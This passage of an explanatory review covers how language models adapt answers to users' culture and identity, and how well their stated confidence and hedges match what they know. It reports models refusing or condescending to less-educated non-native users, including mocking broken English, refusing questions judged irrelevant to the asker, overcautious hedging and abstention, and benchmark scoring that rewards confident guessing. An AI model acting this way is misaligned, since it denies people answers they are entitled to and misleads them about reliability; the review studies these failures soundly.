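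Given the chats, GPT-5.2 accommodated 6.5% of the norms that people follow and 51.7% of their wishes to avoid a norm. It had already scored 47.3% on the second measure without seeing any chats, because an answer that never mentions the family, for example, automatically suits someone who doesn't want the family involved. Even when each person's norms were listed outright, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22.2% of the ones people follow, so missing hints in the chats was only part of the problem.

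These percentages aren't the share of bad answers. On average, each invented Chinese user follows or avoids nearly 16 norms, and no sensible answer about a rash would address them all. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and scored the answers, and it agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the scores.

### Which norms apply to everyone?

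A model also has to distinguish universal norms, such as the ban on torture, from local ones, such as the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 975 universal norms and 2,348 local ones from 49 countries, and tests whether 21 models mistake local norms for universal ones or universal norms for local ones.

The most common error depends on how the question is asked. When models had to label each norm as universal or local, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms local, while no model called more than 8% of the local norms universal. When asked instead about four countries one at a time, models hardly ever tied a universal norm to a particular country, but some tied up to a third of the local norms to a wrong country. Some of those answers may be right, because the scoring accepts only the country that the norm came from.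 Japan shares the chopstick taboo with China, for example, but a "yes" for Japan would count as a mistake.

In the last test, which is closer to ordinary use, the models assessed 5,671 plausible statements, written by GPT-5.5, that got a norm's scope wrong. Excluding one model that kept refusing the task, they accepted the mistake or added wrong guidance of their own in 29% to 51% of cases. Liang and colleagues call these responses harmful, which is a strong word for accepting a mistake about table manners but a fair one when the statement makes a human right sound optional. Six models that had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly still failed on 40% to 42% of the statements, so being able to classify a norm evidently doesn't mean that a model will correct someone who gets it wrong.

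### When the model's default enters people's own writing

Poor fit is harder to spot when software finishes people's sentences than when they read a chatbot's answer. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, some received suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

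The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi as a favourite, but it appeared in three of the 36 essays that Indians wrote with AI. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same without suggestions (12.5%) as with them (13.9%), so most people ignored the suggestions they disliked.

The style changed more than the choice of topic. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", new clothes and gifts, which could describe many festivals. With AI, the average similarity between essays by Indians and Americans rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier could tell which country an email's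 writer came from 83% of the time without AI but only 60% of the time with it, when always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

Some convergence was inevitable, since GPT-4o supplied about half the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The evidence that Indians moved towards Americans more than Americans moved towards Indians is weaker. To test this, the researchers compared writers with AI in one country to writers without it in the other. The shift was larger for Indians (0.22 standard deviations) than for Americans (0.12), but both are small. Each essay also appears in at least 24 of the compared pairs, so tests that treat the pairs as independent overstate the certainty.

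The suggestions saved time for both groups, about 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the Indians accepted more of them and gained less speed from each one. GPT-4o's only information about the writer was the topic and the words typed so far. In a preliminary check, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text included an Indian context. Part of the problem is therefore that the tool made suggestions before the text gave any sign of the writer's culture.

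### Should the facts depend on who is asking?

Akpinar and colleagues sensibly propose that a model may adapt its wording and complexity to the reader's role and knowledge, but should keep the facts the same. A trainee and a pharmacist can get different explanations of the syrup calculation, but both should get the answer 12.5 mL.

They tested this with five sets of factual questions. Some of the one-line descriptions matched the question, such as a trainee biologist asking about biology, and others had nothing to do with it. Every model also had an instruction to be objective. Here are the percentages of correct answers on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and on biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe (PubMedQA):

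| Questions and model | No description | Matching | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 88 | 85 | 60 |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 40 | 48 | 18 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 55 | 44 |
| PubMedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 48 | 42 |

The later models were much steadier, though an irrelevant line about the user still lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the biomedical questions by nine points. To see why, the researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model claimed not to know something but showed no such gap without the description. In 206, it refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the person, as when it told a Colombian swimmer that the inventor of the hovercraft had nothing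 to do with swimming.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8% across 18 stated identities. The amount of factual information the researchers could read from the model's internal states hardly changed, so the identity affected which answer the model gave but left its underlying knowledge intact.

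### Worse answers for people with less education or less fluent English

The people who most need accurate answers from a chatbot may be the least able to check them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for users who weren't native English speakers. The drops were smaller on school science questions, and GPT-4's weren't statistically significant. The largest drops were for non-native speakers with little education.

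Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. GPT-4, by contrast, almost never refused anyone.

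The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and all three models are now old. The closest check on newer ones is *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which stored one line about the user in the model's memory and counted how often the answer left out information critical to a decision. The researchers predicted that saying the user had left school at 15, or spoke English as a second language, would raise this rate by at least 10 percentage points in Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest effect was 8 points, for second-language speakers using Gemini. Most of the other effects were small enough to be chance. This suggests the crude version of the problem has mostly faded, although leaving something out is a different failure from getting a fact wrong.

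A stored preference, such as one for brief answers, did matter, raising Gemini's rate of missing critical information from 16% to 64%. This result is more worrying for the trainee, because a model that has stored "likes short answers" from a chat about recipes may leave out the reminder to check the label, and the trainee would have no way of knowing.

How people write also affects the answers models give them, even when nobody mentions their background. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) took real requests in Chinese for help with writing and had a model translate each into several English versions, from very poor to excellent. The study rated each version's content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) from 1 to 4, then collected answers from 34 open models. Poorly organised requests tended to get less organised answers, but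 the models didn't copy spelling mistakes.

Each extra point on one of these ratings went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size went with an improvement of about 0.21 points. For the rating with the largest difference, moving from worst to best therefore corresponds to 0.42 points, about the same as using a model a hundred times larger.

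Not all of this is unfair treatment, because a request with a low content rating is vague as well as unidiomatic, and no assistant can act on details it doesn't have. Grammar had one of the weaker effects, and among pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The scores also came from an LLM judge whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's. But someone who uses a chatbot because they find it hard to organise their thoughts in English will get answers with some of the same disorganisation.

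### Is adapting to identity itself a harm?

One response to these problems is that models shouldn't guess who people are. The gay man with chronic pain and the safecracker both lost out because the model adapted to them. Models have an oversimplified and partly wrong picture of how societies differ, so even a correct guess about someone's country may lead to the wrong advice. And as Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned about ChatGPT's memory feature, a stored detail can affect every later conversation in ways the user can't see.

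The usual reply is that a model that ignores the reader's culture still favours a particular one. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the US came second. The ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, so the default reflects the models' estimates of American views. In the experiments by Arif and colleagues, advice given without any cultural information fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points, so refusing to adapt answers to the reader's country would widen it again.

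Whether to adapt advice to a reader's country depends on how much people within that country differ and how bad a wrong guess is. Suppose that 70% of people in a country would take a concern to the senior nurse first and 30% would go straight to the doctor. Advice based on the country's usual practice suits the 70%, and a default of "ask the doctor" suits the 30%. But people may mind being stereotyped more than they mind getting generic advice. If they mind it more than about 2.3 times as much (70/30), the default does less harm overall. For a custom that only 55% follow, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Country is therefore a reasonable basis for small adjustments that nobody would resent, such as units or the name of a medicine, but a poor one for assumptions about family, faith or deference.

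What people say about their own situation is much better evidence than the group they belong to. If the trainee writes that juniors on this ward don't question doctors, the model should use that, wherever the ward is. Otherwise, it can ask, or word the advice to work either way: "If the dose still looks high to you, check with the prescriber before giving it, or go through the senior nurse or the ward pharmacist if that's how your ward does it."

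## Humility: does stated confidence match what the model knows?

Suppose the trainee doesn't have the bottle to hand and asks what strength the syrup comes in. The model can't work this out from the message. It has to rely on what it picked up in training, and it may not know. Researchers measure three things about how a model handles this:

- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model says it is 70% sure on a hundred such questions, about seventy of its answers should be correct.
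- Faithful uncertainty is the match between the doubt a model expresses and the doubt measurable inside it, whether or not it is right. If the model names a different strength each time someone asks, it shouldn't sound certain of any of them.
- Abstention is declining to answer because the model doesn't know, as in "I'm not sure, so check the label."

A model can be faithful but badly calibrated. If it learned an outdated strength and repeats it every time, stating it firmly is faithful because the wording matches the model's internal certainty. But if it often makes confident errors like this, it is badly calibrated. A model that always abstains avoids misleading people but doesn't help them.

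### Calibration against the truth

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
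| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. The model was overconfident in the top row and slightly underconfident in the bottom one, and both gaps add to the error.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, though. This model got 71 of 100 answers right. If it had said "71% sure" every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the trainee would have had no idea which answers to double-check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the more extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which also has a calibration error of zero.

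Training can produce something close to this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model's calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.005 when the reward used log loss, which heavily penalises a model for being confident and wrong. However, the model's accuracy also fell, from 9% to zero.

### Estimating the doubt inside a model

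To estimate a model's internal doubt, researchers usually ask it the same question many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so an answer that the model is unsure of tends to change. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, do it like this:

1. Split the model's response into separate claims.
2. Generate 20 more responses to the same question.
3. Have an LLM judge compare each claim with each new response, scoring 1 if the response supports the claim, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. The average is the model's internal confidence in the claim.
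4. Have the judge score how decisively the original response worded each claim, from 0 to 1.

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence

Suppose the model tells the trainee, "It's 100 mg per 5 mL, and it may be sugar-free." If 14 of the 20 new responses support the strength and the other six contradict it, the internal confidence is 0.7. The model stated the strength without hedging, so the decisiveness is 1.0 and the gap is 0.3. If half the responses support the sugar-free claim and the judge scores "may be" at 0.5, the gap for that claim is zero. The average gap across the two claims is 0.15, so the faithfulness is 0.85.

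Turning hedges into numbers is the less reliable half of this comparison. Liu and colleagues chose the judge and instructions that best matched people's ratings of decisiveness, but the correlation was still only about 0.67. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed table based on research into how people match words to probabilities. "Possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" goes up to 0.70, "quite likely" to 0.80 and "very likely" to 0.90. If 14 out of 20 responses agree (0.70), the model should say "likely". Readers differ over what such words mean, so any conversion is approximate.

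The sampling half has limits too. It measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It also assumes the user's message is correct. If asked for the original dose 20 times, the model should answer 12.5 mL every time, which gives an internal confidence of 1.0 even if the trainee's bottle is the 200 mg one. The reminder to check the label addresses doubt about the message, which this method doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues also tried other estimates of internal doubt and set them aside because they aligned poorly with decisiveness, so their choice may make models look more faithful than another measure would.

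### How faithful models are by default

A model whose internal confidence is nearly always high could get a good average just by always sounding certain. To prevent this, researchers group the answers by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then has a gap between stated and internal confidence of almost 1 in the lowest group and almost 0 in the highest, and scores 0.5 overall.

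Most of the 16 models that Liu and colleagues tested did about that well or worse. Without special instructions, their average scores over ten sets of questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often didn't hedge at all, even when their answers varied widely from one attempt to the next. Asking them to express uncertainty helped a little, raising the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each set of questions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

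Improving calibration doesn't necessarily improve faithfulness. For most of the models, calibration error and faithfulness were only weakly related, and two calibration methods made faithfulness much worse. On PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other.

A model can also score well by hedging every claim equally. If it attaches a hedge worth 0.5, such as "possibly", to every claim, its gap is 0.5 at both ends of the confidence range and zero in the middle. The gap averages 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. That is higher than every model above, although readers can't use its hedges to tell which claims it doubts. A score below about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges track its doubt.

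### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which has three OpenAI authors, traces false answers to two causes, one of which is pretraining. A model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also sort true sentences from false ones, by checking whether each sentence's probability is above a cut-off. The researchers proved that a pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting task. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns, which make the sorting easy. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364. It still gives a date, because it has learned that one comes after "was born on".

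Under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. By the same logic, a model is more likely to give the correct strength for a common children's syrup, which appears on thousands of pages, than for a product described in one leaflet.

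This doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot, because later training can teach it to say "I don't know". Such training often doesn't do this because of the second cause, the way benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little.

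Two OpenAI models show how this distorts a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Although o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini started guessing too and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had looked less knowledgeable only because it abstained more often.

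Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and decide which version to release, so this scoring has plausibly taught models to guess. The researchers demonstrate the incentive but don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. Human raters also encourage guessing because they tend to favour assertive answers.

### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, as some human exams have. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

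c − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero when c/(1 − c) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A hospital that wanted the model to name a strength only when it was at least 99% sure would need a penalty of 99 points.

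Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but stating the penalty in the question so that the model can take it into account is newer. The best level of caution depends on the penalty, so a model that isn't given this information may answer too cautiously or not cautiously enough.

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that made the model more reliable.

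The models responded to the stated penalties, mostly by abstaining more as the penalties rose, but not by enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. The trainee won't tell the model that a wrong answer loses 99 points, so the model also has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, and this test doesn't measure how well it does that.

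Developers can use the same rule as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty builds in one fixed threshold. TruthRL, for example, uses a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, whether the question is about a film or a medicine. Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right* instead trains one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that a moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger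 models.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a regularly updated measure of guessing. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as no answer.

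Here are three of the results, from November 2025:

| Model | Fully right answers | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% |

The company calls the figure in the last column the "hallucination rate" and calculates it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not answered)

GPT-5's 81% covers only the questions it failed to answer fully right. It gave wrong answers to 81% of those and abstained or was partly right on the rest, so the figure isn't the share of all its answers that were wrong.

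Because the rate ignores right answers, it doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, 5 wrong and leaves 5 blank, while another gets 10 right, 45 wrong and leaves 45 blank. Both have a rate of 50%. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate of the three models in the table, but it also got the fewest questions right. GPT-5 knew far more than Haiku but also gave more false answers. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right shows that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%.

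Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that combines the two by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1, so it favours answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth.

The word "guess" is also a little loose, because the test can't distinguish a guess from a false belief that the model would repeat 20 times out of 20. Even so, the spread among models on the same test, from 26% to 81%, is striking. Their developers all face the same accuracy-based leaderboards, so it is evidently possible to resist the incentive to guess.

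### Prompting and training for honest hedges

Abstaining withholds useful information when a model is 70% confident about the syrup's strength. Researchers have tried three main ways to make an answer's wording match the model's uncertainty.

The easiest way to bring a model's stated confidence closer to what it knows is to change the prompt. For MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the model as good at judging its own certainty and give it examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score rose from 0.57, with a simple request to express uncertainty, to 0.75 with these prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. When the researchers removed the description and kept the hedges, half to three-quarters of the gain remained, so showing the model how to hedge accounts for much of the benefit. People preferred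 the MetaFaith responses 83% of the time. But a model could also score 0.75 by saying "possibly" every time, so the scores alone don't show that the models hedged the right claims.

In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own hedged answers. They first had it answer each of 5,654 questions ten times, checked how often the answers contradicted one another and added the matching hedge from their table. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the aim is to change only how the model words its beliefs. On PopQA, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 from prompting. Across three sets of questions, its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

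The results also show that a faithful answer can be unhelpful. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This accurately reflected the model's low confidence in the name it had produced, but "I don't know" would have been more useful to the reader.

A third method, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026), trains a model to put a confidence figure on each sentence it writes. The model answers each question several times, and the training rewards faithfulness (how well the figures match the model's actual consistency), correctness, calibration and the right format. The model also has to predict what share of its own figures are faithful. If it predicts 90% and the true share is 60%, its self-judgement score is 1 −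 0.3² = 0.91. For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 plus this score, which can at most double it. Afterwards, a separate model turns the figures into hedges that suit the context.

The researchers compared the methods on ten sets of questions. The table gives average faithfulness, on a revised version of the earlier score, followed by accuracy:

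| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgement | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-judgement | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |
| The same, with figures turned into hedges | 0.82 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

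The small trained models hedged more faithfully than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, much stronger models that scored 0.61 and 0.70 with MetaFaith prompts. The new method also worked about equally well at every level of internal confidence, which it couldn't have done by making the models hedge everything.

The training rewards agreement with the same kind of sampling estimate that the test uses, so a high score partly reflects learning the test. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points in this comparison, far more than in its original tests on other models. Those tests used short factual questions, while this comparison included maths and reasoning. Adding self-judgement raised Llama's faithfulness but worsened its Brier score, the average squared gap between internal confidence and whether the answer was right, from 0.20 to 0.26. Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.26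 to 0.19. The largest models trained in the study have 8 billion parameters, so how well the method works on a frontier model is still unknown.

### Does "likely" mean the same thing each time?

All these scores are based on how people would interpret hedges. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, so that "perhaps" reliably means 80% sure, and a user could learn to interpret them. Liu and Cohan tested this idea with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). For each model and task, they averaged the model's internal confidence across all sentences with a given hedge, and treated that average as the hedge's meaning for that model.

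GPT-5's confidence words had fairly stable meanings within one kind of task. A dictionary of those meanings, worked out on some questions, predicted the model's internal confidence on similar questions with an average error of 0.11. The error rose to 0.26 when the dictionary came from a different task. A user who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in trivia couldn't safely assume it means the same in medicine.

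Models' internal confidence ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different hedges mostly fell in a narrow band, so swapping "possibly" for "likely" told a reader little. For most models, much of the apparent consistency in how hedges ranked from task to task came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady at 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they use.

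Liu is the lead author of this study, of MetaFaith and of the reinforcement-learning paper, and all three estimate internal doubt in much the same way. The findings would be more secure if a different group confirmed them using a different estimate.

### Too much caution

A model also fails when it hedges or abstains on a question it can reliably answer. "It might possibly be around 12.5 mL" makes the trainee doubt a sum that the model gets right every time. Under the faithfulness formula, hedging to 0.5 on a claim with an internal confidence of 1.0 is penalised as much as stating a claim with an internal confidence of 0.5 as fact. The scoring rule also penalises excess caution. With t = 0.75, abstaining at 95% confidence gives up an expected 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points.

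The AA-Omniscience rate, by contrast, improves when a model withholds right answers. A model that gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 30/60, or 50%. If it withheld half of its right answers out of timidity, the rate would fall to 30/80, or 37.5%. The model would look more honest while giving the same number of wrong answers and half as many right ones. This is another reason to read the rate alongside accuracy.

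A better check is to make the model guess on the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. The SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right. That is a success rate of roughly 9% on the questions it had been declining, assuming its other answers stayed about the same. On average, then, it was right to abstain at any confidence threshold above 9%, and few of its abstentions were overcautious. If half of those forced guesses had been right, the same 63% abstention rate would have meant that the model was withholding many correct answers.

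## Humility: do readers notice doubt and act on it?

Suppose the trainee reads in the model's answer that the syrup is "probably 100 mg per 5 mL, but check the label". Even if "probably" perfectly matches the model's uncertainty, it has no effect unless the trainee notices it, interprets it roughly as intended, and checks the label. Any of these steps can fail, and most experiments test only one or two of them.

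The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose three people each ask the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model gets 70 right:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
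| Trusts half the answers, at random | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 |
| Trusts selectively | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87 |

Both of the more sceptical readers trust the model less, but one ends up with 20 fewer correct answers and the other with 17 more. If a study reports only that trust fell, we can't tell whether readers' answers got better or worse.

### What readers take from the wording

When a model doesn't hedge, readers have little idea how much it knows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 122 people ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were generally too high. The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, so the models were right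 only 50% to 63% of the time.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

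Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them spot the wrong answers. Showing the working in the syrup answer may therefore make a wrong dose more convincing.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I'm sure it's" 88%. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the overall range is far too wide to be chance.

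Readers notice a hedge at the start of an answer, but they may misjudge how much doubt it signals when a model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, from "impossible" (0) through "toss-up" (0.50) to "definite" (0.99), with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then calculated which values would best predict whether a model's answers were right. The two sets of values differed substantially. For example, models often used "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to it, so a reader who assumes the usual meaning will doubt some answers that deserve more trust.

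When the researchers used the human values to score hedges from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the scores still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where more confident wording went, if anything, with wrong answers, and a reader can't know whether the wording of a particular answer is a useful guide or a misleading one.

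### Hedges in other languages

People who share a language don't agree on a single number for a hedge. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recruited ten people in each of seven languages and asked them for the lowest and highest probability they would assign to each of 80 hedged or confident answers. The average range in English ran from 39% to 61%. Hindi had the widest ranges, at 29 points, and Italian the narrowest, at 22. The researchers dropped anyone who gave a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%, or a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40%. This is a sensible way to catch careless answers, but it may also have removed people who read those phrases differently.

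Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves, since GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set in each language and its strongest Japanese wording may be milder than in the other languages.

Terranova and colleagues also compared several measures of models' confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by how consistently they gave the same answer, then their hedges (converted to numbers using the readers' ranges), and last the percentages they stated. On this evidence, a hedge like "it's very likely" is a safer guide than a stated percentage like "I'm 90% sure", even though the percentage looks more exact.

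Readers can interpret a hedge one way and act on it another, as two studies of Japanese readers show. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilinguals for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English, with only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the opening was weak, moderate or strong, even though Japanese readers in the other study heard less certainty in confident phrases.

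Rathi and colleagues combine this with the models' errors in a simple formula:

overreliance risk = share of firmly worded answers that are wrong × how often people rely on firm wording

For GPT-4o in English, that is 11.3% × 66.3%, or about 7.5%. In Japanese, it is 14.9% × 78.9%, or 11.7%. These figures apply only to firmly worded answers, and 59% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers had a weak marker. The formula assumes that people rely on firm wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. In this experiment they could not distinguish the two, because they never saw the answer.

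People relied even more on answers with plain openings like "The answer is..." than on answers with emphatic ones. A plain answer already sounds certain, as Grice would have predicted, so it can convey too much confidence without emphatic wording.

### Do hedges lead to better decisions?

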